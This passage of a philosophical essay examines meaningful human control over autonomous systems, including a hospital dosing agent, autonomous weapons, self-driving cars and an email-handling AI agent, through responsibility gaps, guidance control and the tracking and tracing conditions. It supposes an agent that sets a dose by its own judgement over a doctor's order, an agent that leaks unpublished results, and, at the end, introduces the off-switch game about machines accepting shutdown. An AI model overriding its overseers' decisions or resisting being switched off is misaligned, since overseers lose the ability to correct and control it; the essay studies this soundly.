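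| Active responsibility | People's awareness of their duty to prevent harm, and the ability and motivation to fulfil it | The engineers look only at how much nursing time the agent saves |

These gaps don't always occur together. Perhaps nobody deserves blame for the dose in bed twelve, even though the hospital can explain exactly how it happened. Or the doctor may be plainly to blame for ignoring an alarm, but unable to explain the agent's recommendation.

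Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that bureaucracies and companies produced gaps in culpability long before machines could learn, because so many people contribute to what these organizations do. AI adds to the problem by involving more people and making the results harder to predict or explain. A crash in a partly automated car might involve the driver, the manufacturer, several software firms, other drivers whose journeys supplied data, and the agencies that set standards and license drivers.

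They also explain why it matters in practice when no one can be blamed. People who know they will have a good excuse have less reason to be careful, and their victims are less likely to get compensation. Angry people may look for a scapegoat. These are good reasons to care about blame, but they are partly about incentives and money, and the law can provide some of both without proof of fault.

### Answering without being at fault

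The law already holds some people liable for harm regardless of fault. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) explain in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that some forms of legal responsibility, including strict liability, require only fairly simple causal control over events. Criminal responsibility usually also requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A legislature could therefore make hospitals pay for every harmful dose, but it couldn't fairly convict a manager of manslaughter on the same basis.

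The philosopher Maximilian Kiener has proposed a moral counterpart, which he calls strict answerability. Baum, Kiener and colleagues apply it to AI agents in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026). They think someone who deploys an agent must answer for what it does even if she wasn't at fault, because she had a chance to take precautions beforehand.

Their running example is a woman who leads a research group and lets an AI agent sort her messages, draft routine replies and arrange meetings, handling dozens of items an hour. Suppose it sends a colleague's unpublished results to a journalist. She had set it up carefully and had no reason to expect this. She may not deserve blame, but it would be outrageous for her to tell the colleague that the leak had nothing to do with her. She owes him an account of what she told the agent to do and why she let it write to journalists, and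 probably an apology. Many people have the same reaction to Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would try to comfort the driver, but we would think badly of him if he shrugged and drove on.

Baum and colleagues also distinguish four things that can go wrong between a person's wishes and an agent's behaviour. The person may specify her wishes badly, the system may translate them badly, the agent may not comply, or later inspection may miss the problem. They think where responsibility lies depends on which of these failures occurred. If the research leader never said that unpublished work was confidential, the colleague should ask her about it. If she said so clearly and the agent sent the results anyway, he should also question the firm that made the agent.

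Strict answerability gives someone the job of explaining a harm, but it doesn't make anyone blameworthy. It could also become a formality. If a hospital apologises promptly after every harmful dose but changes nothing, nobody should accept its answers. And the person who has to answer may be able to explain her own choices but unable to find out why the agent acted as it did.

On this view, a person is answerable for an agent only if they had a real opportunity to limit it, test it or decide not to use it. A nurse who arrives for her first night shift on a ward where the managers installed the agent months ago had no such opportunity. The managers are answerable for the agent, though she may be answerable for how she watched the screen.

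### Credit that goes missing

Automation can leave no one to credit for a result, just as it can leave no one to blame. In "Automation, Work and the Achievement Gap" (2021), John Danaher and Sven Nyholm argue that achievement is a large part of what makes work meaningful, and that automation can take it away. To achieve something, a person has to bring about a good result through her own skill and effort. A nurse who learned over twenty years to judge a patient's pain from the way he holds his shoulders has achieved something when he sleeps through the night. If she only approves a machine's recommendation and he sleeps just as well, the result is as good, but she has much less to be proud of.

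Achievement is different from the moral worth of an action, since a nurse who approves a dose out of concern for the patient acts as well morally as one who worked out the dose herself. It is also different from blame, and this difference matters for policy. A hospital can appoint a manager to answer for the agent's errors, and a law can make the hospital pay for them, but neither can make the agent's skill the manager's achievement.

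The obvious objection is that when technology takes over one task, people can still achieve things in others. Photographers no longer mix their own chemicals, but their pictures can still be achievements because choosing what to photograph remains difficult. Similarly, if the agent calculates doses, a nurse might become very good at talking to frightened patients. This objection holds only if enough difficult and valuable work remains and employers let people do it.

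If the argument about achievement is sound, people need to be more involved than the arguments about blame require, because achievement depends on doing the skilled part of the work. But the argument appeals to the worker's interests, and those don't justify leaving a patient in avoidable pain so that a nurse can be proud of relieving it.

### Dying without being considered

The argument about respect would apply even if there were no gaps in responsibility. In a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council, Christof Heyns, then the United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, called on states to halt, for the time being, the development and use of robots that could select and kill people without further human intervention. One of his reasons was that a decision to take a life requires human deliberation, and that machines, which have no morality and cannot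 die, should not have that power. Peter Asaro had argued the year before that killing someone justly, like convicting someone in court, requires a human being to judge the particular case, and that no law can delegate that judgement to a machine.

One can put the argument like this:

1. Killing a person with the respect they deserve requires someone to consider whether there is good enough reason to kill them.
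2. Only a being that understands what a human life is worth can consider this.
3. Machines don't understand it.
4. So if a machine selects and kills a person, and no human being has considered the decision, the machine's users treat that person as an object.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain that this is an objection of principle, separate from the worries that robots will make mistakes or leave nobody responsible. If it is right, it applies even to a machine that never kills a civilian. The premise about what machines understand could fail one day, but the argument would still hold for any machine that lacks that understanding.

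The premise about what respect requires is the most doubtful. A landmine kills whoever steps on it, and nobody considers whether that person should die. Sparrow accepts the comparison and counts this lack of consideration as part of what is wrong with anti-personnel mines. Artillery is a harder case for the premise. A gunner who shells a position miles away doesn't consider the soldiers there one by one, and few people think he treats them as objects any more than a rifleman does. A defender of the premise can reply that the gunner's commander at least considered whether to attack that position. But a commander who sends a drone to attack tanks in one valley for one hour has also considered what to attack and where. The two cases then differ by degree, in how large the area is, how long the order lasts and how much may change in the meantime.

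The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher (2016) objects that people use the word "dignity" too freely, and thinks it makes little difference to those under attack whether a bomber has a pilot. Amanda Sharkey (2019) accepts that autonomous weapons can offend against dignity in several senses, but argues that other weapons do too, and that campaigners shouldn't rely on this objection alone. The fact that other weapons share this fault doesn't make autonomous ones acceptable, but it suggests that the fault isn't specifically that a machine decides.

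A soldier who shoots a legitimate target while thinking about his lunch gives the man's life no consideration, so his victim seems no better off than a drone's. But the soldier could have considered it. He might have noticed that the enemy was barely more than a boy and held his fire, and his comrades can reproach him if he didn't. A drone's victims have no such chance of mercy. However, as Heyns acknowledged, a drone also won't kill from hatred or panic, as soldiers sometimes do. Respect for the people in the valley surely includes caring about whether a soldier or a drone is more likely to kill them wrongly.

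Sparrow later returned to the subject in "Robots and Respect", which he discussed in an interview with Ethics & International Affairs (2016). There he argues that the objection is strongest if the robot itself does the killing. If soldiers kill by means of the robot, whether using it is disrespectful depends partly on convention, as it does with the treatment of the dead. He still favours a ban. But relying on convention may make the argument less secure, because conventions about weapons have changed before.

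In its strongest form, the argument requires a person to consider each killing before it happens, with enough time and information to decide against it. Someone who only supervises a hundred drones and can call them off doesn't meet that requirement, even if her army can hold her responsible for what they all do.

### Acting for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser (2015) argue that no list of rules can capture moral judgement, so nobody could program a machine to have it. They think that even if a machine always did what a good soldier would do, something would still be wrong, because the machine couldn't act for the right reasons.

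Purves, Jenkins and Strawser argue from two imagined soldiers, both of whom obey every rule. One hates an ethnic group and joins a just war because it lets him kill its members legally. The other is a sociopath, to whom the deaths he causes mean nothing. If a decent soldier could do the same job, most people would rather send her. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser think that an autonomous weapon resembles the sociopath. They count this as an objection to such weapons, but one that could be outweighed if the weapons saved enough civilians.

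The racist soldier is not a very useful comparison, since his hatred insults the people he kills and a machine has no hatred. The sociopath is a closer match, but people have other reasons for not wanting to send him, such as what he might do when nobody is watching. If we could be certain that he would always obey the rules, the only objection left would be that his actions lack moral worth, and that doesn't usually wrong the people they affect. For example, Kant's shopkeeper earns no moral credit for charging fair prices out of self-interest, but he doesn't cheat the child who buys from him.

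Defenders can reply that it matters more why someone kills us than why someone sells us bread. Perhaps it does, but a rifle doesn't act for the right reasons either, and people look to the soldier's reasons instead. If an autonomous weapon is also a tool, the reasons that count are the commander's. Robillard rejects the argument about reasons, along with Sparrow's, and thinks neither shows that such weapons are wrong in principle.

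If the argument works, human control requires more than having a person approve each attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven repeat a warning about operators who merely press a button "in a reflex when a light goes on". Such an operator has some power over the weapon, but she isn't acting for the reasons that could justify killing anyone.

### Courts and welfare offices

Machines also help decide who gets bail and who loses a welfare payment. These decisions are less final than killing, but people often feel that a human should make them. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the legal scholar Aziz Huq (2020) considered whether such a right could be based on people's interest in taking part in decisions about them, receiving reasons, or having the state treat them as individuals. He concluded that the case for a general right is weak, and proposed a right to a well-calibrated machine decision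 instead.

A system is calibrated if its estimates match what happens. Of the defendants it gives a 20% chance of missing their trial, about 20 in 100 should miss it. A judge might do much worse. She can't always say what influenced her, and she may be harsher on defendants who remind her of someone. So we should compare machines with actual judges rather than ideal ones.

The feeling that a person should be in charge might really be about accountability. When an office stops a welfare claimant's payments, she wants to know why, to correct any mistake and to reach someone who can restore the money. A clerk who reads the computer's answer aloud gives her none of these things. If the computer's decision comes with reasons and she can appeal to an official who can overrule it, she gets most of them. Closing what Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call the public accountability gap would come closer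 to meeting her needs than having a person make the first decision.

Two considerations still favour keeping a person in charge. First, a calibrated system can be right about defendants as a group but fail to account for the one who will certainly turn up because her sister has promised to drive her to court. If the form has no place for such facts, she needs a person to tell. The second consideration applies mainly to criminal sentencing, and less to decisions such as calculating a tax refund. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci note that punishment can express public condemnation. A court condemns an offender on behalf of the people he has wronged, and it is doubtful that software could do this, however accurate its predictions.

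### One ward and several kinds of control

A hospital might try to meet all these demands by having the nurse approve each change of dose. With thirty patients, she would have only seconds for each request and would soon approve them by reflex. The argument about respect seems to favour this arrangement because a person would consider every decision, but she would not be considering the patients properly or, in the relevant sense, acting for good reasons. The hospital could still easily blame her if something went wrong.

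On the view that the real danger is a control gap, the hospital should instead spend the money on testing the agent and setting safe limits, even if the nurse then makes fewer decisions. Strict answerability is compatible with this, as long as a manager with the power to reject the agent answers for having chosen it. If the testing made the ward much safer, it would be perverse to keep the nurse approving every dose for the sake of the patients' dignity.

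Most of these changes are also too small for anyone to think respect requires deliberation. Nobody needs to weigh the value of a patient's life before raising her rate from two millilitres an hour to two and a half. The decision is different when the only dose that will relieve a dying patient's pain may also shorten his life. The hospital has good reason to leave that decision to a doctor who has talked to him, and to prevent the agent from making it in the doctor's place at night.

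## Meaningful human control as response to human reasons

If the dying patient asked to stay awake until his daughter arrived, a good doctor would give him less painkiller that evening, because his request would give her a new reason to consider. The most developed philosophical account of meaningful human control starts from this ability to respond to reasons, and describes when a system of people and machines has it too.

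### Guidance control

The account draws on a debate about free will. The philosopher John Martin Fischer denies that people must have been able to do otherwise to be responsible for an action. He calls this ability regulative control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why with an example. Frank Zappa is playing the banjo because he wants to. Unknown to him, a demon called Jerry Garcia will manipulate him into playing if he shows any sign of stopping. Frank shows no such sign, so the demon does nothing. Frank couldn't have done otherwise, but he seems to play as freely as he would have without the demon.

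Fischer says Frank has guidance control. According to Cyr's *Is Semicompatibilism Unstable?*, Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold that an agent has guidance control over an action if and only if the action comes from the agent's own moderately reasons-responsive mechanism. The "mechanism" is whatever part of the person's psychology actually produced the action, such as ordinary deliberation. To test Frank's mechanism, we leave out the demon and suppose that Jimi Hendrix asks him to play the guitar instead. Frank's deliberation responds to reasons if it would then lead him to put down the banjo.

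A moderately reasons-responsive mechanism must meet two requirements, the first stricter than the second. It must recognise reasons, including some moral ones, in an understandable pattern across a range of possible circumstances. It must also act on a sufficient reason to do otherwise, but only in one possible case where it recognises such a reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *State of the Art* supplement gives the example of Matilda, who is waltzing and would stop for $1,000 but not for $100. If she would stop for exactly $1,000 and no other sum, she would fail the first requirement because her responses would not form an understandable pattern. In another case, she hears that her mother is badly hurt, admits that she ought to help, and keeps dancing. She is still responsible, because she recognises the reason and would act on others. If responsibility required acting on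 every good reason, nobody who knowingly did wrong would be responsible.

The mechanism must also be the person's own. Fischer and Ravizza think people make it their own by taking responsibility for it, which means seeing that their choices affect the world, accepting that others may fairly resent or thank them for those choices, and basing both beliefs on the evidence in an appropriate way. This is supposed to exclude someone whose way of deciding a manipulator installed. Critics ask whether a manipulator could install the right beliefs too. They also point out that the requirement seems to excuse a person who never accepts that anyone may blame her, even though this refusal is often part of what she is guilty of.

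Another complaint is that Fischer and Ravizza give no general rule for what counts as the same mechanism. This is mostly a philosophical puzzle when applied to people, but it becomes more practical when the mechanism includes software that its makers have recently updated.

### Snow and wolves

In 2018 Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven applied guidance control to automated systems. They cite the idea that a mind can extend beyond the head, as Otto's may extend to his notebook, and propose that the mechanism behind an action can include devices. On this view, the mechanism behind a drone strike can include the commander, the drone, its software and the institutions that decide who answers for what. This approach suits machines that act unsupervised, because guidance control doesn't depend on whether someone could have stopped the action at the last moment.

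To say what responding to reasons means for such a mixture, they borrow from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. A tennis fan is watching Federer about to beat Nadal at Wimbledon, and goes to make coffee. Rain stops play, and the BBC shows last year's final, in which Federer also beat Nadal. The fan comes back, sees Federer serving for the match, and switches off, satisfied that he has won. Play later resumes and Federer does win. The fan's belief is true and he had good grounds for it, but he doesn't know that Federer won, since he would have believed it even if Federer had lost. Nozick therefore adds two conditions for knowing some proposition P:

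- If P were not true, the person would not believe it.
- If P were true, the person would believe it.

A belief that meets them "tracks" the truth, as the mercury in a thermometer tracks the temperature. A machine can fail as the fan did. One image classifier seemed to tell wolves from huskies perfectly, but most of its wolf photographs had snow in the background, and it relied on the snow. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

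Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want systems to track both the relevant facts and the relevant reasons of the people behind those systems. A weapon should detect children at a target if and only if they are there. It should also behave differently if the commander's moral reasons for attacking were different. They don't require perfect tracking, and they allow people to set the minimum reliability.

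### Tracking and tracing

They state two necessary conditions for meaningful human control:

- The tracking condition requires a system to be demonstrably and verifiably responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, and to the relevant facts, however many devices or layers of software separate people from the effects.
- The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying the system who meets two requirements. This person must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have. The same person must understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may have legitimate moral reactions to them because of those effects and their own role.

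Tracing adapts a familiar idea about drunk drivers. A driver may be too drunk to control the car when she crashes, but she is still responsible because she chose to drink knowing that she would drive. The 2018 account lets us trace responsibility to other people as well as to earlier moments.

The hand-set infusion pump responds only to its dial, but the system includes the nurse. If the doctor had ordered one millilitre an hour, the nurse would have set one. If she saw the patient's breathing slow, she would turn the rate down. The system tracks the doctor's reasons and the patient's breathing through her, and it stops tracking the breathing when she is busy elsewhere. Tracing is easy because she understands the pump and knows that people will ask her about the dose.

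The pump with a sensor tracks breathing between the nurse's visits, so automation has improved human control in this respect. But it could have the same fault as the wolf classifier. Suppose the sensor measures chest movement and a feverish patient starts to shiver. The sensor might register the shivering as healthy breathing, causing the pump to raise the rate. The tracing condition is also harder to meet. If the engineer knows about the problem with shivering and only the nurse knows that she will have to answer for this patient, neither meets the condition alone, so the manufacturer has to warn the nurse about the problem.

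This separation can become severe with the ward agent, and the case closely resembles an example in the 2018 paper. The programmers of an autonomous weapon know how limited it is, but they don't feel responsible for its use because they assume that commanders will take that responsibility. The commanders know they are responsible for its use, but they have had too little training and overestimate the weapon. Nobody means harm, and each group understands half of the problem, but no one satisfies the tracing condition. The firm that sold the ward agent and the managers who bought it could easily be in the same position.

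An official procedure won't necessarily give commanders enough control over autonomous weapons, because requiring them to assess a weapon doesn't make them able to. One proposal is that commanders have enough control if they follow NATO's procedures for choosing targets. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reply with a list by Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, of what a general would have to assess first, including how accurate the weapon is, whether it can operate within the law in that particular place, whether the staff could switch it off immediately, and whether the enemy could tamper with it.

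The phrase "in a position to understand" helps with one objection to Fischer and Ravizza, since a manager can't escape responsibility by refusing to think about it. But a manager who could have read the agent's test results and never did also meets this condition. She is rightly to blame if something goes wrong, but that doesn't make her patients safer. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want more than someone to blame, because they say that tracing should ensure there are people able and motivated to prevent harm. The hospital should therefore require actual understanding from at least one person, even if the wording doesn't.

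Researchers have begun to adapt the conditions to particular fields. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) studies drivers of partly automated cars. *CARE Drive* (2026) tests whether driving models respond to human reasons. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) replaces moral reasons with scientists' standards.

### One condition without the other

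A system can track reasons well and still fail the tracing condition. Suppose the ward agent responds properly to what doctors and patients want, but the firm that made it has gone bankrupt and nobody still understands how it works. Its doses are good now, but nobody could say whether they would stay good if the hospital switched to a new drug.

The reverse is also possible. The hospital's chief pharmacist may know the agent ignores patients who ask for less painkiller. She dislikes this and knows people could fairly blame her for leaving the agent on, but the ward has too few nurses to set the pumps by hand. She satisfies the tracing condition, but the agent fails the tracking condition because it gives the same dose whatever the patient's reasons are.

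A nurse who has to approve every change may satisfy neither condition. Once she approves everything by reflex, her reasons make no difference to any dose. If nobody has explained how the agent chooses rates, and she assumes a doctor has already checked them, the doses don't trace back to her understanding either. No dose changes without her approval, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would compare this to phobic behaviour, which a person's mind causes but doesn't rationally control.

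By the same reasoning, a system can be under control without anyone standing by to press a button. They suggest that a car that can't safely handle cyclists might still be under meaningful human control if planners gave automated cars their own lanes. A hospital could similarly restrict the agent to patients with healthy lungs. This makes the tracking condition easier to meet because the agent has to respond less often to things it can't detect.

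### The car that does what it is told

Tracking still leaves open which reasons a system should respond to. Giulio Mecacci and Filippo Santoni de Sio arranged reasons on a scale by how closely they bear on what a system does. Proximal reasons, such as a driver's intention to brake now, are at one end. They are usually simple and close in time to the action. Distal reasons are further away and more general, and include the driver's plan to get home, the values behind the plan, and the traffic laws that constrain it.

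The main example is a dual-mode car, which can drive itself on some roads but requires the driver to stay alert and take over if necessary. The car turns when the driver turns the wheel, brakes when he presses the pedal, and drives itself when he tells it to. If he looks away and a lorry crosses in front, the car may not detect it and may crash. The car would have stopped if he had braked, so in one sense he had control until the crash. But he also planned to arrive safely, and nothing in the car responded to that plan when he stopped paying attention.

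In 2016, a driver died in a car in autonomous mode because its system mistook a white lorry for part of the sky. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio argue that a better system would have detected that the driver wasn't ready to intervene, then slowed down and pulled over. This would have required more automation, but it would have given the driver more meaningful control.

Software that acts all week can fail in the same way without making any single mistake. Baum and colleagues describe this happening to the research leader whose AI agent manages her correspondence. The agent turns down meetings when her diary is full, which is a good reason each time. But students tend to ask at short notice, so over the week most of the people it turns away are students. She cares a great deal about supervising them, and would be appalled if she saw the pattern. Baum and colleagues conclude that she needs to give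 the agent her distal reasons before it starts work, because they would never come up if she approved refusals one at a time.

The scale doesn't determine which reasons should take priority when they conflict. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggest one possible policy, which is that a system should follow the most proximal reason that doesn't conflict with a more distal one. In their example, John is driving home when he sees a wreck and doesn't feel like stopping. He presses the accelerator, but his car disconnects the pedals, pulls over, calls the emergency services and tells him to go and help. The legal duty to rescue prevails because it is more distal than his wish to get home.

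The policy is less attractive on a hospital ward. If the hospital has a general plan to keep pain low, a patient's request to be less drowsy today is the more proximal reason. The policy would let the plan override it, even though a reason isn't important just because it is general. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio accept that a different policy could give more weight to individual freedom, and that people will have to choose between policies.

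### When people disagree

John's case also shows that a system can be under human control without being under the control of the person using it. The 2018 account requires the system to respond to human reasons, but these might come from designers, programmers or legislators rather than the user. A car that obeys traffic law over its driver's objections can still meet this requirement.

On the ward, the surgeon may want a patient awake for an examination when the patient wants to sleep, while the manager wants to use less of an expensive drug. No dose can satisfy all three. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that deciding whose reasons are relevant means deciding which norms and values the system should follow, and that people can therefore disagree about whether a system satisfies the tracking condition. Two inspectors could agree about everything the pump did overnight and still disagree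 about whether it was under meaningful human control.

This objection isn't fatal, because any account that tells hospitals whose wishes should prevail has to take sides on the same questions. But "under meaningful human control" is an incomplete description. A hospital should say whose reasons the agent tracks, about what, and whose take priority when they conflict. If it reports only that the agent is under human control, a patient might reasonably assume that the agent responds to her wishes when it actually responds to the manager's.

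In a harder case, a commander knows that her autonomous weapon can't comply with the laws of war, but uses it anyway in an unlawful attack because it gives her an advantage. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that both conditions hold, because she understands the weapon and will have to answer for the attack, and the weapon responds to her reasons, even though they are plainly bad. They conclude that a system can be under meaningful human control and still do terrible things.

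This conclusion is sensible, since the commander shouldn't escape blame by saying that her weapon was out of control. But it also seems to imply that the pharmacist could gain control of her agent by lowering her standards, which she shouldn't be able to do. The agent failed the tracking condition because it ignored patients' requests, which she thought mattered. If she stopped caring about those requests, the agent would start to match her reasons.

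### The reasons people have and the reasons that move them

An ambiguity in the word "reason" helps explain this. A motivating reason is what moves someone to act, and a normative reason is a consideration that really counts in favour of acting. Suppose a doctor stops a painkiller because she has read the wrong chart and believes the patient is allergic to it. Her belief is her motivating reason. But the patient isn't allergic and is in pain, so there is a normative reason to continue.

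Herman Veluwenkamp argues that the tracking condition has to be about normative reasons. The condition comes from theories of responsibility such as Fischer and Ravizza's, which say that an addict who can't stop taking a drug lacks control because he can't respond to the good reasons he has to stop. He does act on motivating reasons, since he wants the drug and believes that taking it will satisfy him. If responding to those were enough, he would have as much control as anyone. So an account of human control that relies on these theories must use normative reasons too.

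This solves the pharmacist problem. Her patients' requests are good reasons to lower the dose whether or not she cares about them, so her indifference wouldn't help the agent pass. But it seems to give the wrong result for the unlawful attack, because the weapon can't respond to the reasons against unlawful killing.

We can keep both verdicts by remembering that the system includes the commander. Before she launched the weapon, she recognised the reasons against using it and could have acted on them, as Matilda could have gone to her mother. Moderate responsiveness requires only that. The commander and the weapon together could respond to good reasons, although the weapon alone could not. If she had believed that the weapon would spare civilians, the result would be different, because the relevant facts could not have influenced the attack.

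### Reasons that belong to nobody

Veluwenkamp thinks normative reasons create another difficulty. Some of them, which philosophers call agent-relative, depend on who a person is. For example, a son may have a reason to visit his mother that a stranger doesn't have. Other reasons are agent-neutral, meaning they are reasons for everyone. Classical utilitarians, who hold that people should always do whatever produces the most happiness, think all moral reasons are agent-neutral. On their view, if a lower dose would make the patient happier, the doctor, the software engineer and any passer-by all have a reason to lower it.

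His argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. An account of meaningful human control should tell us who is responsible when a system does harm.
2. The tracking condition is supposed to help do this, by identifying the people whose reasons the system tracks.
3. If all reasons are agent-neutral, no reason belongs to one person more than to another.
4. So if all reasons are agent-neutral, the tracking condition can't help to identify who is responsible.

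Defenders of the account could deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, but then their theory about machines would require them to reject utilitarianism. They could also return to motivating reasons, which always belong to someone, but they would then lose the support of the theories of responsibility. Veluwenkamp prefers to give up the second premise, so that the tracking condition specifies only how the system should behave and the tracing condition alone determines who is responsible.

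Baum and colleagues reply that people's roles make the reasons theirs. The research leader should keep unpublished work confidential because she belongs to a particular institution, and should make time for certain students because she is their supervisor. Even if confidentiality ultimately matters for reasons that apply to everyone, she includes it in her instructions to the agent because of positions she holds, so an agent that tracks these reasons is tracking hers. Baum and colleagues concede that this limits the account to cases where someone has such a role.

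The reply works well in a hospital, where people have distinct roles. Anyone passing a patient's bed has some reason to want her pain to stop, but only her doctor has a reason to write the prescription. The reply works less well for someone who releases an AI agent on the internet for fun and has no particular duties to the people it deals with. A utilitarian could also object that a role creates a real reason only when performing it does the most good, so everyone ultimately shares that reason. Baum and colleagues could answer that this explains why the doctor has her role but doesn't give that role to everyone else.

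Even so, Veluwenkamp's own solution is simpler and loses very little. The tracing condition already requires a person who understands the system and the moral reactions they may face because of it, so it can identify someone responsible whichever theory of reasons is right. Roles are more useful for working out what the system should track, because the research leader can use them to decide what to write down.

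### Controlled or merely well behaved

Suppose the ward agent improves until it responds to every good reason without anyone telling it to. It lowers the dose when a patient's breathing slows and keeps her alert for her son's visit. Its doses vary exactly as the doctors' reasons do, because the agent and the doctors respond to the same facts. This agreement doesn't show that the doctors control the agent, just as two accurate clocks agree all day without either controlling the other.

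If the tracking condition is about normative reasons, this agent seems to meet it without anybody controlling the agent. The tracing condition also requires a person who understands the agent and is answerable for it, but doesn't require her to have any power over it. A head nurse may know that an excellent colleague will always do the right thing, and may be ready to take the blame if the colleague doesn't, without controlling what the colleague does. Since Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call their conditions necessary, they can accept that something more is needed. To control the agent, the doctor must also be able to get a different dose by changing her mind.

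One could test for this by keeping the medical facts the same and changing only what the doctor or patient decides. But a patient's decision about her own pain is a good reason to change the dose, so a perfectly well-behaved agent would respond to that too. The difference shows when the person in authority makes a slightly bad decision. Suppose the doctor orders one and a half millilitres an hour for a patient, and the agent correctly calculates that two would be better, though both rates are safe. If the agent follows the order only when it judges that best, the dose still depends on the agent's judgement. If the doctor controls the agent, the patient gets one and a half, though the agent may first tell the doctor why it disagrees.

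Susan Wolf argues that a person who can't help doing the right thing for the right reasons is no less free or praiseworthy, since the ability to act irrationally would add nothing worth having. If that were ever true of the ward agent, it might deserve credit for its doses, but the doctor still wouldn't control them. A hospital that wants her in control has to sometimes accept a slightly worse dose so that she can correct the agent when it is wrong.

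## Whether control can be defined precisely enough to design for

If a hospital wants its doctors to control the ward agent, it has to say so in a contract, and the firm that sells the agent has to be able to check whether it has met that requirement. The phrase "meaningful human control" isn't defined precisely enough for this. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control*, treat the word "meaningful" mainly as a sign that people still have to agree on a definition. Amoroso and Tamburrini write in *Toward a normative model of meaningful human control over weapons systems* that even those who want to require such control over weapons haven't settled what it would involve. Liu and Xu reported in 2025 that the phrase still had no universally accepted definition.

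### When a definition is precise enough

Many countries have two rules against drunk driving, one that forbids driving with more than a set amount of alcohol in the blood and one that forbids driving while unfit to drive. Two police officers with working breathalysers will nearly always agree about whether a driver is over the limit, but they may disagree about whether he is fit to drive. Fitness is what other people on the road care about, and a driver who has been awake for thirty hours can be sober and still dangerous.

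A definition of control is precise enough to design for if it passes three tests:

- Agreement: two competent inspectors who examine the same system separately would reach the same verdict.
- Failure: some designs that people might really build would fail.
- Purpose: a system that meets the definition would secure whatever people wanted control for.

The alcohol limit does well on agreement and failure, and fairly well on purpose. "Fit to drive" does well on purpose but less well on agreement.

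The failure test is there because inspectors will often agree by chance if almost every system passes. Suppose two inspectors each pass 90% of systems at random, independently and without examining them. They will both pass a system 81% of the time and both fail it 1% of the time, so they will agree about 82% of systems.

### Four properties for designers

In *Meaningful human control* (2021), Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues tried to turn the tracking and tracing conditions into four properties that engineers could build into a system.

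The first is an explicit moral domain. Makers of automated cars already define an "operational design domain", the roads, weather and other conditions in which a car may drive itself. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues would also include what the system ought and ought not to do. The ward agent may be able to raise a dying patient's dose at night, but the hospital could put that decision outside the agent's domain.

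People and software also need compatible representations of the task, each other's limits and who is doing what. Nobody is steering a car if the driver thinks the car is steering and its software treats the driver as steering.

The property about ability and authority comes as a pair of inequalities, which Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues take from work on human-machine systems:

ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

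Nobody should answer for more than they have the authority to control, or have authority over more than they are able to control.

Finally, there should be explicit links between what the system does and people who know they are responsible. Anyone who makes a morally important decision about the system should be aware of their responsibility when they make it. After something goes wrong, it should be possible to find the human decisions that led to it.

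They apply the properties to automated cars and to an imagined hiring system. Applicants record answers to set questions, and software scores them on their facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice. The software was trained on interviews with current staff and their performance reviews. The employer chooses the pass mark, but neither the employer nor the applicants get an explanation of the scores. The system does badly on the properties because the employer has authority over who gets an interview without the ability to judge the scores, and a rejected applicant cannot find out which human decision counted against her.

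So some plausible designs fail. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues say that a system completely lacking one of the properties isn't under meaningful human control. But most systems will have each property to some degree, and they leave how much is enough to a careful study of each situation. Two inspectors could therefore agree that the hiring system fails but disagree about nearly any better system. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also say that the properties are necessary but not sufficient, so they don't claim that a system with all four would pass the purpose test.

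Some parts of the properties are easier to check than this suggests. Suppose the nurse has to approve every change of dose, and the agent wants to change each of its thirty pumps six times an hour, which makes 180 requests an hour. If she needs two minutes to look at a patient and a chart, she can properly consider only 30. She has authority over six times as many decisions as she is able to make, and two inspectors who timed her work would agree about that. They could also pick fifty doses at random and look for a record of who set the limits on each. But a manager's signature doesn't show that she knew what she was taking responsibility for.

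### A score for drivers

Outside the military, researchers have probably applied the idea of meaningful human control most extensively to automated driving. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) describes earlier work in which Calvert and his colleagues divided a driving system into the driver, the vehicle and the surrounding traffic. They then used a model to evaluate how far each person involved could exert meaningful control and to produce a score.

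The score covers only the tracing condition, so it helps show whether the car's behaviour can be traced to capable people, but not whether the car responds to their reasons. It also can't remove the need for judgement, because somebody has to decide how to combine the parts. In an invented example, a driver gets 0.9 for skill and 0.2 for attention, and the pass mark is 0.5. She passes if inspectors take the average, 0.55, but fails if they take the lowest number, 0.2. Both methods give exact scores, but the choice between them depends on whether skill can make up for inattention, which it can't on a motorway.

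Calvert's own framework covers any autonomous system. It maps everyone who can influence the technology, starting with the user and any remote supervisor, then the designers and trainers, and finally regulators and society. For each, an organisation works out what they can control, what they know, and how they could improve the system after a failure. In a medical example, this means stating whether the doctor, the hospital or the supplier is ultimately responsible for a diagnosis, and having the software warn doctors when its confidence is low.

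Drawing a map like this could be very useful to the hospital, which might discover that nobody is responsible for training the night nurse. But Calvert collected no data, and he excludes the technical side of making a system respond to human reasons from the framework. He says that research on measuring meaningful human control is still under way, and that the measures tend to be specific to one field. *CARE Drive* makes a start on what the driving score leaves out by testing whether driving models respond to human reasons.

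Calvert argues that the breadth of the concept of control, which used to look like an obstacle, is a strength. That seems right for someone planning a system, who wants to be reminded of the regulator and the training budget, but not for an inspector, who has to give a yes or no answer.

### The off-switch game

Computer scientists have also tried starting with a much smaller piece of control and defining it exactly. In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and co-authors published the off-switch game, a model of whether a machine would let a person switch it off.

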